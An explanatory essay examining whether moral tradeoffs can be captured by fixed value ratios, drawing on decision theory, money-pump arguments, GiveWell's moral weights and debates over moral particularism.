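# Can moral judgements be summarised by fixed value ratios?

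## What a fixed ratio between moral values would be

Most people feel that some moral goods matter more than others. Saving a life seems to count for more than curing an illness, and curing a serious illness for more than sparing someone a headache. Such a feeling is a moral urge, a pull to judge or act in a certain way on moral grounds before any theory comes in. Some people also put a number on the comparison, such as how many cured illnesses are worth one life. This number is a value ratio, which is how many units of one good a person treats as worth one unit of another. A fixed ratio is a value ratio that stays the same across amounts, contexts, ways of asking and time. Some people hold that moral judgement contains fixed ratios, or that people should adopt them even if it doesn't. Others think that moral tradeoffs shift with context, or that some pairs of values have no exact ratio.

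A post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, takes an unusually literal approach to the idea. It offers readers 240 questions for working out their own utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better). The post condenses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good for their own sake to sixteen values, including health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, freedom and just distribution. Comparing each value with every other gives 120 ratios, which the post's author believed could describe a person's utility function. To guard against framing effects, someone playing alone invents two stories for each pair, one in which the first value is gained at the expense of the second and one in which the reverse happens, which makes 240 questions.

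A commenter asked whether the 120 ratios were independent. If the goods come in quantities and the ratios are constant, then for any three goods A, B and C, the ratio of A to C is the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C, so only 15 of the ratios are independent.

Each of the 16 values pairs with 15 others, and halving the product removes the double counting, which gives 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 ratios. If each value has a weight and each ratio is one weight divided by another, 15 numbers determine all 120 ratios. This is because doubling all sixteen weights leaves every ratio unchanged, so one weight can serve as the unit, leaving 16 − 1 = 15. In practice, a person could compare health with each of the other fifteen values and calculate the remaining ratios. For example, if health is worth 4 units of freedom and 20 of beauty, then one unit of freedom must be worth 5 of beauty. The fifteen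 comparisons need not all include the same value. Csató and Bozóki (2026) explain in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* that the comparisons only need to link every item to every other, directly or through intermediates.

The remaining 105 comparisons are redundant if a person is consistent. They are needed to check whether the person is consistent, because fifteen answers that only just link sixteen values cannot contradict one another.

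Another commenter replied that ratios ought to multiply for a perfectly rational being, but that humans are not like that. A further reply said that this confused arithmetic with psychology. Numbers multiply no matter who is thinking about them, and psychology can settle whether a model built from such numbers fits people.

### From a ranking to a fixed ratio

The proposal rests on four claims, each stronger than the one before:

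1. A person's moral judgements form a ranking.
2. The differences in value between the things ranked have measurable sizes.
3. The ratios between goods stay constant as the amounts change, and they multiply.
4. Those ratios hold across contexts and over time.

A ranking requires completeness, which means that for any two options, the person ranks one higher or ranks the two equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a moral case in which this is doubtful, a comparison between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone with no view about which is better has not judged them equal, so their ranking is incomplete. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, a forced choice always produces one and completeness is guaranteed. But most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that one thing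 is better, which a person may not have. A survey with no "cannot say" option therefore assumes completeness and cannot test it.

A ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Suppose someone ranks saving 1 life above curing 10 people of blindness, and curing those 10 above curing 5,000 people of migraine. Their ranking is transitive only if they also rank saving the life above curing the migraines. If they rank curing the migraines above saving the life, their judgements form a cycle, and no assignment of numbers can represent them, because the number for saving the life would have to be larger than itself.

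A finite set of options can be given numbers that match their ranking if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 1,000, 2 and 1. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that such numbers don't support comparisons of averages. If one pair of outcomes is numbered 2 and 4 and another is numbered 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes but raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's.

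Value ratios must also be multiplicatively consistent, meaning that the ratio of A to C equals the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C. If one life is worth 4 cases of blindness, and one case of blindness is worth 25 broken legs, then one life is worth 100 broken legs. Someone who answers 60 breaks this rule, even though their ranking of the three is transitive. Obata and Shiraishi (2026) note in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* that the rule holds for every triple of items exactly when a single set of weights generates all the ratios.

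A person can also have a flawless ranking and no constant ratio. Let x and y be amounts of two goods, and let the value of having both be √x + √y. Every combination gets one number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. The value of a little more x is 1/(2√x) per unit, and of a little more y, 1/(2√y) per unit. Dividing the first by the second gives the marginal ratio of x to y:

√(y/x)

At amounts (1, 1) the ratio is 1:1. At (1, 9) it is 3:1, because y is now plentiful and a small amount of x is worth three times as much y. The ratio is lower for a whole unit of x, since going from 1 to 2 units of x adds as much value as going from 9 to about 11.7 units of y. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, and they normally expect a good to trade for less as a person gets more of it. A ratio that doesn't depend on the amounts requires a weighted sum such as 3x + y, where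 a unit of x is always worth 3 units of y.

Ratios can also multiply consistently without being constant. Suppose we add a third good, so that value is √x + √y + √z, and a person has the amounts (1, 9, 36). A little x is then worth 3 times as much y, a little y is worth 2 times as much z, and a little x is worth 6 times as much z, so the ratios multiply (3 × 2 = 6). But if an interviewer asks about y and z in a story where the person has 1 unit of each, the answer is 1:1, and 3 × 1 is not 6. The mismatch arises because the interviewer changed the starting amounts between questions, even though the person's values stayed the same.

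The post's own stories are a poor way to measure a fixed ratio. In one, a dissident lies in hospital under a hostile regime, and each day spent speaking to allies adds a day to the recovery. The reader divides the week between speech and health, and the split, such as 3½ days each, is recorded as the ratio between the two values. One commenter objected that answers would nearly always be all or nothing, and that the post should ask how many days in hospital would make a day of self-expression not worth it. The objection is right for a person with constant ratios, because if a day of speech is worth two days of health, all seven days go to speech. An even split suggests diminishing returns, but even then the split doesn't give the ratio of the weights. If the value of x days of speech and y days of health is 2√x + √y, the weights are 2:1 but the best division of the week is 4:1. The post did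 allow that further research might replace the ratios with a curve.

The remaining claim, that ratios hold across contexts and time, can fail even when the others hold. Suppose that in January a person counts a lost life as equal to 4 cases of blindness, a case of blindness as equal to 25 broken legs, and a lost life as equal to 100 broken legs. In June, the same person's answers are 2, 30 and 60. Each set is consistent, since the first two ratios multiply to give the third, but the value of a life measured in broken legs has fallen by two-fifths.

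### What utility numbers measure

The standard theory of utility does not support treating the ratio of two things' utilities as a fixed ratio between their values, although talk of utility suggests a number attached to each thing. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how asking people about gambles can reveal more about their preferences than the order they rank things in.

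The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with holidays. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes. The odds are adjusted until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their preference scale. Bangkok is then at 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or at 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both scales describe the same preferences equally well.

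| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Bangkok ÷ Cardiff | Share of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Second scale | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4/5 | 3/4 |

Changing the scale changes the ratio of levels but not the ratio of differences. The same is true of temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to anyone whose ranking of gambles is complete and transitive and meets two more conditions. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options, with the same probability, leaves the preference between them unchanged. The theorem shows that such a person has a utility function that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.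 Ratios measured from zero would mean something only if there were a special reason to treat some option as the zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out.

Moral tradeoffs can avoid this problem by using a common baseline. We can measure how much better saving a life is than helping nobody, measure how much better curing an illness is than helping nobody, and divide the first by the second. The result is a ratio of differences, which the theory allows. *Pinpointing Utility*, another LessWrong essay, gives the example of someone for whom a day as a whale is 500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day. That person is indifferent between a guaranteed sandwich and a 1/500 chance of the whale day. Ratios of this kind can be multiplied, so if a sandwich is also worth a 30% chance of sun instead of rain, a guaranteed sunny day is worth a 1/150 chance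 of the whale day.

These ratios still differ from the ones people usually have in mind. A ratio of 500 doesn't make the whale day worth 500 sandwiches eaten in a row, because the unit was the step from no sandwich to one, and the next sandwich need not add as much. The difference matters more in moral cases. Suppose someone is indifferent between curing one patient for certain and a 1/10 chance of saving a life. On the utility scale, the life is worth ten times the cure. But if the value this person places on curing n patients grows as √n, it takes 100 cures to equal the life. The two figures agree only if each further cure counts for as much as the first, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't guarantee that.

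If value added up the way lengths do when rods are laid end to end, we could get ratios between levels of value directly. Measurement theorists call this extensive measurement. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* rejects it as a plausible account of value, but finds measurement through gambles plausible for certain sorts of extrinsic value, the value a thing has because of its relation to something else. The sixteen items in the LessWrong post are supposed to be valuable in themselves, so neither conclusion gives the post much support.

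### Whether people judge this way, and whether they should

All four claims can be read as descriptions of how people judge or as standards for how they should, and the answers may differ between the two readings. A person could accept that nobody's moral urges come with stable ratios and still want a hospital board to adopt some, or could think that people do trade off lives at a steady rate and ought to stop. Surveys mainly provide evidence about how people judge, so defending a standard requires other arguments, such as the argument that a trader with cyclical preferences can be exploited.

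The standard is also less demanding in places than the full list of conditions suggests. Many decision theorists do not think rationality requires completeness. They ask only that a person's existing judgements could be extended to a complete set without breaking transitivity or any other rational requirement. *Pinpointing Utility* accepts that humans currently lack consistent preferences, and treats the wish for consistency as one more intuition to weigh against the rest. It asks, when the theory conflicts with a firm judgement, "Are we ironing out garbage inconsistencies, or losing valuable information?"

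An investigator first has to know that the inconsistency is not just noise, meaning variation in a person's answers that does not reflect a difference in what they value. Obata and Shiraishi observe that a slip of attention or an ambiguous question is enough to produce a cycle. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave a sensible test in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (excerpted in 2006). Items lie on a single scale if the distance between every two of them agrees with the separation found by experiment, within the errors of measurement. Logarithms turn ratios into such distances, since log 4 + log 25 = log 100. If a person who should answer 100 broken legs gives 70, 140, 90 and 115 on four occasions, the scatter explains the misses. If they answer 58, 61, 60 and 62 while the other two ratios stay near 4 and 25, the scatter is too small to explain the gap from 100, and the inconsistency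 is real.

Some departures from exact multiplication come from the response scale. A common scale for such comparisons, devised by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, offers the whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals, 17 possible answers in all. Four items need six comparisons, which makes 24,137,569 possible sets of answers, and Obata and Shiraishi report that only 343 of them are perfectly consistent. A person who values one good at exactly one and a half times another cannot say so on this scale. Exact multiplication is therefore too strict a test, and the relevant measure is how far the answers depart from it.

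People may also use the scale so that their answer for A against B is not the mirror image of their answer for B against A. *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models such answers as an underlying ranking plus a systematic distortion specific to each item. The distortion leaves the ranking unchanged as long as twice the largest distortion is smaller than the smallest gap between two items. But even a distortion too small to reorder any items changes the ratios between them. Asking in both directions, as the LessWrong post recommends, would reveal some of this distortion, but would not separate it from noise unless the player also answered the same questions again.

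## The case for fixed ratios

People who defend fixed ratios often begin with scarcity. Money, time and hospital beds run out, so helping people in one way means not helping them in another. Whoever makes the choice has traded one good against the other, even if they never state how much of one they would give up for the other.

### Choices under scarcity

GiveWell (2025), a charity evaluator that directs donations to health and anti-poverty programs, asks readers to compare three uses of the same sum: doubling the income of six very poor households for a year, correcting clubfoot in five children, or preventing one child from dying of malaria. Choosing one to fund means ranking it above the other two. GiveWell publishes the ratios it uses for such decisions and calls them moral weights. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, sparing a child a lifetime of disability from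 clubfoot as 30, and preventing the death of a five-year-old as 134.

On those figures, and leaving out side benefits such as higher earnings later, correcting five cases of clubfoot is worth 150, which is more than preventing the death of a child. Some readers will think this is wrong. Because the weights are explicit, they can see that reversing the ranking would require a weight below 27 for each case of clubfoot or above 150 for the child's life.

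A single choice only sets a bound on a ratio. A donor who prevents the death instead of treating the five children has treated a death as at least as bad as five cases of clubfoot, but the figure could be six or six thousand. A long series of choices narrows it down. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. His options include a liver transplant that saves one life for $1,000,000 and a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could swap them, save two more people and have $900,000 left over. Once no such swap remains, there is a price per life below which he has bought every option, except those too large for his remaining budget, and above which he has refused every option.

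Yudkowsky notes that Robert need not have any price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and refuses everything above $600,000, any figure in between fits his choices equally well. Yudkowsky adds that the price is not a fixed ratio between two values. Robert doesn't care about money for its own sake, and if his budget doubled, he would work further down the list and pay more per life.

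In practice, there is no single price for saving a year of life. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) collected figures for 587 American measures. Some saved more money than they cost, others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved, and the median was $42,000. If only years of life mattered, moving money from the most expensive measures to the cheapest would save many more of them. Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, objects that the research Tammy Tengs and John Graham based on such data depends on controversial moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. This matters because unequal prices are wasteful only to the extent that the things bought are interchangeable.

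Declining to state a value doesn't remove the tradeoff. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped calculating the monetary value of lives saved by new rules on fine particles and ozone, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. The agency said its earlier estimates were too uncertain. It still counts what the rules cost companies, according to the journalist Umair Irfan. The economist W. Kip Viscusi told Newsday that this set the value of expected lives saved at zero, which he called unprecedented. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, said it still considers lives. If the agency rejects a rule that would cost $200 million and prevent 100 deaths, with nothing else at stake, it has treated preventing a death as worth less than $2 million.

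### Yudkowsky's argument for multiplying

Scarcity forces people to trade goods off, but they could use a different rate each time. Yudkowsky argues for a steady rate in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*. He grants that moral argument can start only from intuitions, but he thinks that when intuitions conflict, we should override those that ignore quantity.

Yudkowsky's main example is an experiment in which two Israeli psychologists asked people to help pay for a life-saving treatment. Some could give to a group of eight sick children and others to one child from the group, with the same target sum. The single child attracted far more money. Yudkowsky thinks a single child arouses more feeling, and that "the brain can't successfully multiply by eight". If the other seven children instead made helping the first less valuable, it is hard to see why the billions of children elsewhere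 in the world don't have the same effect.

His positive argument starts from the premises that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, and that the value of saving a life here doesn't depend on how many other people are alive or doing well elsewhere. If each life saved adds the same amount regardless of the others, saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. Two goods that both add up in this way can be traded off at a constant rate.

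The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Someone who values saving n lives at √n always prefers more lives to fewer, so they don't make the mistake about the eight children. But in Yudkowsky's own example, $100 can fund either five efforts that save 5,000 lives each or one that saves 50,000. If they apply the square root to each effort separately, the five efforts score about 354 in total and the single one about 224, so they choose to save 25,000 people instead of 50,000. They can avoid this by applying the square root to the total number of lives saved, but then the value of rescuing someone today depends on how many strangers other people have already rescued, which is hard to believe.

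The premise is less convincing for other goods. A second friendship or a second beautiful building may well add less than the first, and several of the sixteen values in *240 questions for your utility function* are like this. Yudkowsky allows that the value of a single event, such as someone composing music, may be arbitrarily complicated, but he wants simplicity when people multiply that value by quantities and probabilities. He accepts that two independent harms are exactly twice as bad as one, which commits him to the view that enough trivial harms outweigh an atrocity.

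He also rejects the idea that some values take absolute priority over others. People say that no sum of money is worth a life, but they will drive an extra mile to save $10. If life had absolute priority, money would never affect a decision, since almost every choice slightly changes somebody's risk of death. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with the same point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law forbids harm to humans. If that law had strict priority, the other two laws would never affect the robots' behaviour. This is a good argument that lives and money trade at a finite rate, but the rate could still vary.

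### Ratios as a way to examine values

Stated ratios can also show people what they disagree about. Researchers who study priorities for the long-term future have proposed asking people for a goods-to-bads ratio, meaning how much good they think it takes to outweigh a given amount of bad. The ratio affects whether to prioritise preventing human extinction or preventing futures full of suffering.

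Suppose Ana and Ben both expect the future to contain 1,000 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Ana thinks 100 units of happiness outweigh one of suffering, so she expects a good future and wants humanity to survive. Ben requires 10,000, so he expects a bad one. Their disagreement is moral. Carla shares Ana's ratio of 100 but expects only 10 units of happiness per unit of suffering. Like Ben, she expects a bad future, but she disagrees with Ana about facts, so evidence could settle their disagreement.

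*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, people thought that a population needed more happy than unhappy members to be good overall. In a pilot study, the researchers asked 172 people how many happy people a new world would need to contain, alongside 10 people who generally suffer, before they would create it. The median answer was 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. An evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* objected that the approach implies an unrealistic "hedonic arithmetic". There are no agreed units of happiness or suffering, so a ratio such as 100 to 1 means little until someone specifies which kinds are being compared. A person might want decades of happiness in return for a minute of torture but only an hour of happiness in return for a week of depression. If one ratio of goods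 to bads describes people's judgements, those who give high figures in one dilemma should also tend to give high figures in others.

GiveWell's history shows why stating ratios is useful and how much they can change. In early 2019 its weights, based on its staff's views, were 48 for preventing a child's death and 85 for preventing an adult's. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* points out that the staff were in many ways distant from the experience of poverty. IDinsight surveyed about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. GiveWell then moved both weights to 100, and later adjusted them by age after surveying about 70 large donors. Preventing the death of a five-year-old now counts for 134 and that of a forty-year-old for 86, so the child's weight has risen from just over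 half the adult's to more than one and a half times it. Without explicit weights, the disagreement between staff and recipients would have been much harder to notice.

GiveWell calls its current approach unsatisfactory. For some programs that raise incomes, it has added a second funding threshold for donors who value income gains twice as much as GiveWell does in its standard model. An organisation can evidently use ratios as a working tool without believing they are fixed.

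### A money pump for a cycle

None of this shows that anything is wrong with a person whose ratios conflict. The best-known argument that something is wrong is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the person paying for what they already had.

Suppose a donor has the cycle described earlier, ranking the life above the blindness cures, the blindness cures above the migraine cures, and the migraine cures above the life. The donor controls a grant that will save the life. A broker offers to move it to the migraine patients, then to the blind patients, and the donor accepts both times. Finally, the broker offers to move it back to saving the life for a fee. A donor who prefers this to curing blindness should be willing to pay some small amount, say $20. The grant is then back where it began, and the donor is $20 poorer. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tells a similar story in *Money-Pump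 Arguments* (2022) about a dean who sells a professor three job contracts in a circle, and concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the victim of a money pump treats each choice as their last. A donor who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards. They would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them with the life saved but $20 poorer. They prefer the migraine cures to that outcome, so they refuse the second offer and pay nothing.

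This defeats the simple pump, but others survive it. Wlodek Rabinowicz described one in *Money Pump with Foresight* that relies on a persistent exploiter. It had a weakness, since it assumed that people would go on trusting their own future rationality even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the weakness by using problems in which the choice that foresight recommends ends the dealings. In a pump of this kind from *Money-Pump Arguments*, the broker makes up to three offers, and the donor can accept only one:

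1. Pay $20 to keep the grant for saving the life.
2. Move the grant to the blind patients.
3. Move the grant to the migraine patients.

The donor would accept the third offer if they reached it, because they rank the migraine cures above saving the life. At the second offer, the choice is therefore between curing blindness and curing migraines, and they would choose to cure blindness. So at the first offer, the choice is between curing blindness and saving the life at a cost of $20. Because the donor foresees these later choices, they pay the $20, although they could have kept the same grant for nothing by refusing every offer.

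### Sticking to a plan

The donor might instead decide at the outset to refuse every offer and then keep to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson replies that this is much less attractive once someone explains how it works. At the third offer the donor still thinks that curing the migraines is better, so refusing means choosing what they consider worse. If adopting the plan changes their mind, so that they now rank saving the life highest, they have avoided the problem by giving up their cyclic ranking, as the argument's conclusion requires. If the plan makes them unable to accept later offers, their situation is no longer the one described, in which they could accept them.

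The donor could also care about keeping to the plan for its own sake. Gustafsson answers that a past plan gives no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it have lapsed. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally care about, which a purely formal theory of choice would not do. This is his most vulnerable answer where morality is concerned, since many people think it matters how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a traveller who pays an airline for a round trip. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but doesn't mind because they wanted the trip. Rabinowicz also doubts that being exploitable proves a person irrational.

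Gustafsson's argument applies even if such brokers are rare, because it concerns the structure of a person's preferences. He holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet.

### A money pump for ratios that do not multiply

Suppose a person treats 1 unit of A as worth 10 of B, and 1 of B as worth 10 of C, but 1 of A as worth only 50 of C. They start with 100 units of C and trade at their own rates.

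| Trade | Rate used | Holding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 C for 10 B | 1 B = 10 C | 10 B |
| 10 B for 1 A | 1 A = 10 B | 1 A |
| 1 A for 50 C | 1 A = 50 C | 50 C |

The person has lost half their holding, and seven rounds would leave them with less than one unit of C. At exactly these rates they are indifferent to each trade, but a tiny bonus would make them want to trade. The same trades in reverse would turn 50 C into 100 C, so the loss depends on someone else choosing the direction.

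Like the simple pump for a cycle, this one works only if the person considers each trade singly, because looking ahead would stop them from trading. But constant ratios that don't multiply together consistently always contain a cycle. This person prefers 1 A to 9 B, 9 B to 80 C, and 80 C to 1 A. The three-offer pump therefore works on them too, and the earlier arguments about sticking to a plan also apply.

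The argument also assumes that the person minds the loss, which is easier to accept when the loss is in lives. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes someone who trades apples and oranges at inconsistent rates and ends up with three fewer apples and no more oranges. A hospital can lose lives in the same way. Suppose one department gives up saving eight 70-year-olds to save two children, while another twice gives up saving one child to save two 70-year-olds. Together they save four fewer 70-year-olds and no more children. This loss happens without a broker tricking anyone, and the hospital could have avoided it by considering both budgets together.

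The assumption that the ratios hold at every quantity is a more serious limitation. Suppose each unit of C is worth 1 and each unit of A is worth 50, however many the person has. B has diminishing value, so the first unit is worth 10 but ten units together are worth only 50. This person will truthfully give the same three answers: 1 A is worth 10 B, 1 B is worth 10 C and 1 A is worth 50 C. But the pump fails at the first trade, because the person won't give up 100 C for 10 B that are worth only 50 C to them.

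If the money pump works, it supports two parts of the case for fixed ratios: that moral judgements should not form cycles, and that constant ratios should multiply. It gives no reason to think that the ratios are constant. It also doesn't rule out changes over time, because Gustafsson assumes that preferences stay the same throughout the trades.

Completeness and measurable differences in value need further arguments. Someone with no view about which of two goods is better may be permitted to make a losing series of trades, but they don't have to, so Gustafsson needs extra principles to show that they are irrational. To get measurable differences, he also needs the independence and continuity conditions on gambles. For continuity, he offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the more general claim that anyone who can't be represented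 as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one.

Conflicting ratios would cause a person losses, but that isn't evidence that the person's ratios agree. The argument also doesn't show how to resolve a conflict. The person in the table could stop the losses by raising the value of A to 100 C, lowering the value of B to 5 C, or deciding that A is worth only 5 B.

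## The case that moral tradeoffs depend on context

A person whose ratios conflict may not have to revise any of them, because the ratios might apply to different situations. The trader lost half their holding by trading at three rates: 1 A for 10 B, 1 B for 10 C, and 1 A for only 50 C. Suppose the first two rates apply when a unit of A has a weight of 100, a unit of B has 10 and a unit of C has 1, and the third applies when the weight of A has fallen to 50. The three rates then reflect two sets of weights, each of which is consistent.

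On this view, the ratio of A to B is a function of the context c, where w_A(c) is the weight of one unit of A in that context:

r(c) = w_A(c) / w_B(c)

Fixed ratios are the special case in which r(c) is the same in every context. If r(c) varies, ratios can be multiplied together only when they come from the same context. Someone could then run a money pump only if they were able to switch the context between trades.

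A ratio can also vary for reasons that don't require a new theory of value. The amounts may have changed, since a good with diminishing value trades for less as a person gets more of it. The wording may also have changed. Psychologists have found in framing experiments that someone may give one ratio when a survey question is worded in terms of the patients who would live and another when it is worded in terms of those who would die. Few people who notice that the outcomes are identical would defend both answers.

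The context theory is about people who would defend both of their judgements, even though the weights differ. For example, someone might give less weight to the injuries of a driver who caused a crash than to those of a passenger, because they think causing the crash is a reason to treat the two patients differently. The weights can change even when the amounts and the wording stay the same.

### Features that change sides

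Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and does nothing. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Shelly Kagan (1988) objected to this kind of inference in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan thinks the inference assumes that a factor that ever matters must matter in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This in turn assumes that an act's moral status is "the net balance or sum" of the effects of its separate factors. But factors may interact. Perhaps killing is worse than letting die only when the agent doesn't want the person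 dead. The distinction would then not matter in Rachels's pair, where both men want the death, but it could still matter to a doctor choosing between giving a lethal injection and withdrawing treatment.

Fixed ratios require a similar assumption, since they give each unit of a good the same value whatever else is present. A view inspired by Kant, which Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses, breaks that assumption. On this view, happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if they are vicious. Some invented numbers show the pattern:

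| | Happy | Unhappy | Effect of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous person | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Vicious person | −6 | −2 | −4 |

Making someone happy counts in favour of an act in the first row, where the person is virtuous, and against it in the second, where the person is vicious. If a year of schooling for a child is worth 2 in either case, happiness is worth three years of schooling for the virtuous person and minus two years for the vicious one. A fixed ratio can't be positive in one case and negative in the other, and an average of the two figures would be wrong in both.

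Brown shows that a sum can reproduce even this pattern if we choose the parts carefully. Brown treats whatever follows from a description as part of it, so "virtuous and happy" has "not both vicious and happy" among its parts. In the example, we can assign these values:

- −8 to "not both virtuous and happy"
- −2 to "not both virtuous and unhappy"
- 8 to "not both vicious and happy"
- 4 to "not both vicious and unhappy"

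Three of the four statements are true of any given person, and adding their values gives the figures in the table. For a virtuous and happy person, the sum is −2 + 8 + 4 = 10. So value can be written as a sum here, but nobody can supply units of "not both vicious and happy" or trade them for schooling. Fixed ratios require the goods that people actually weigh, such as happiness, to contribute a constant amount, and the dispute is about whether they do.

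The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds a much more general view, called holism about reasons. He argues that any consideration that is a reason for something in one case could be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. Its humour is usually a reason to make it, but could be a reason to keep quiet while a friend is describing a death in the family.

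Dancy's terms for the role of context are easy to express as changes in the weight of a consideration, such as the humour of a remark. A receptive audience is an enabler, without which the humour would have no weight. A sombre mood that needs lifting is an intensifier, which raises the weight, and an attenuator would lower it. The remark's offensiveness may be a defeater, which reduces the weight to zero.

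Defeated reasons threaten fixed ratios, but outweighed reasons don't, because they keep their usual weight. Suppose a remark is both funny and offensive, and its humour normally counts for +5 and its offence for −20. If the offence merely outweighs the humour, the remark scores −15. If the offence defeats the humour, the humour counts for nothing and the remark scores −20. We can tell these apart by comparing the remark with an equally offensive one that isn't funny. If the funny one is no better, its humour has no weight in that setting.

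### How much context a model can hold

In *Ethics without reasons?*, Roger Crisp (2007) objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples aren't ultimate. Humour probably matters because of something else, such as the pleasure it gives, and that may have a more constant weight. Crisp adds that the suffering an act causes to a non-rational being seems to count against the act in every case. This is a good reply to the claim that every reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another. But it gives little support to fixed ratios, because a consideration can always count against an act and still vary in how much it counts.

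Other critics accept holism but deny that it rules out general principles. If a limited number of enablers and defeaters work in regular ways, a principle can list them. Some go further and count the circumstances as part of the reason itself. For value ratios, this means treating the happiness of the virtuous and the happiness of the vicious as two separate goods, each with a fixed weight.

Splitting each good into versions with and without a circumstance works well for one circumstance. But ten circumstances that can each be present or absent would split every good into 1,024 versions. The sixteen values from *240 questions for your utility function* would become 16,384 goods, too many to summarise anyone's moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar worry that if each reason is a large bundle of facts, the same reason may seldom occur twice.

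At the other extreme, particularists such as Dancy doubt that moral thought depends on principles at all. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that particularists are committed to denying that any finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, which he thinks makes it hard to understand what "counting in favour" of an act means. A context model that can be written down is such a formula, so it is a form of generalism, the belief in moral principles, even though it does not use fixed ratios. Its principles specify which circumstances change which weights.

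### Consistency as one more moral urge

*Pinpointing Utility* treated the wish for consistency as one intuition among others. *To Be Particular About Morality*, a LessWrong post, uses the same idea to defend inconsistent judgements. It assumes that there are no moral truths and that a person's morality is just their set of moral urges. It then compares two imaginary thinkers, B and C. B dislikes the conflicts among his urges, so he builds a system of general principles and follows it even when it conflicts with an urge. C also cares about mathematical consistency, but she starts from her urge in a particular case and multiplies when the numbers change. She adopts a general principle only if she cares about it more than about all the urges it would override.

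The two agree that they would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They disagree about pushing a man to his death to stop it. B would push, since four additional people live in both cases. C multiplies her urge to save a life by four. The result outweighs her urge not to pull the lever but falls short of her stronger urge not to push someone to his death. She would push for five. (The post's author admits that C's urges are unusual.)

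C's tradeoffs are a simple example of the context model. The value she places on saving lives grows in proportion to their number, but the weight she puts on causing a death depends on how she causes it. That weight is below four lives when she pulls a lever and between four and five when she pushes. B sees this as a contradiction because he thinks the two acts are morally the same, while C thinks they are different kinds of act.

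The post makes the bolder claim that someone can consistently spend $5 on a good deed a hundred separate times but refuse to spend $500 on a hundred of those deeds at once, as long as they care about each choice and not about the total. It argues that the wish for choices to add up is "still just a moral intuition", and that calling its violation a fallacy means ranking that intuition above the others. It concedes that such a person would be open to a huge amount of manipulation, but argues that this matters only to someone who wants to avoid being manipulated.

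This argument is less persuasive when the good deed is saving a life. Someone who saves a stranger usually cares about what happens to the stranger, and each of the hundred strangers gains as much from the single payment as from a separate one. A person who refuses to pay the $500 leaves a hundred people to die whom they would have saved one at a time. They can say that totals don't matter to them, but then they have to explain what mattered about each rescue. The argument also doesn't favour C over B. If no way of handling conflicting urges is better than another, both of their ways are permissible, and anyone who wants to use fixed ratios still can.

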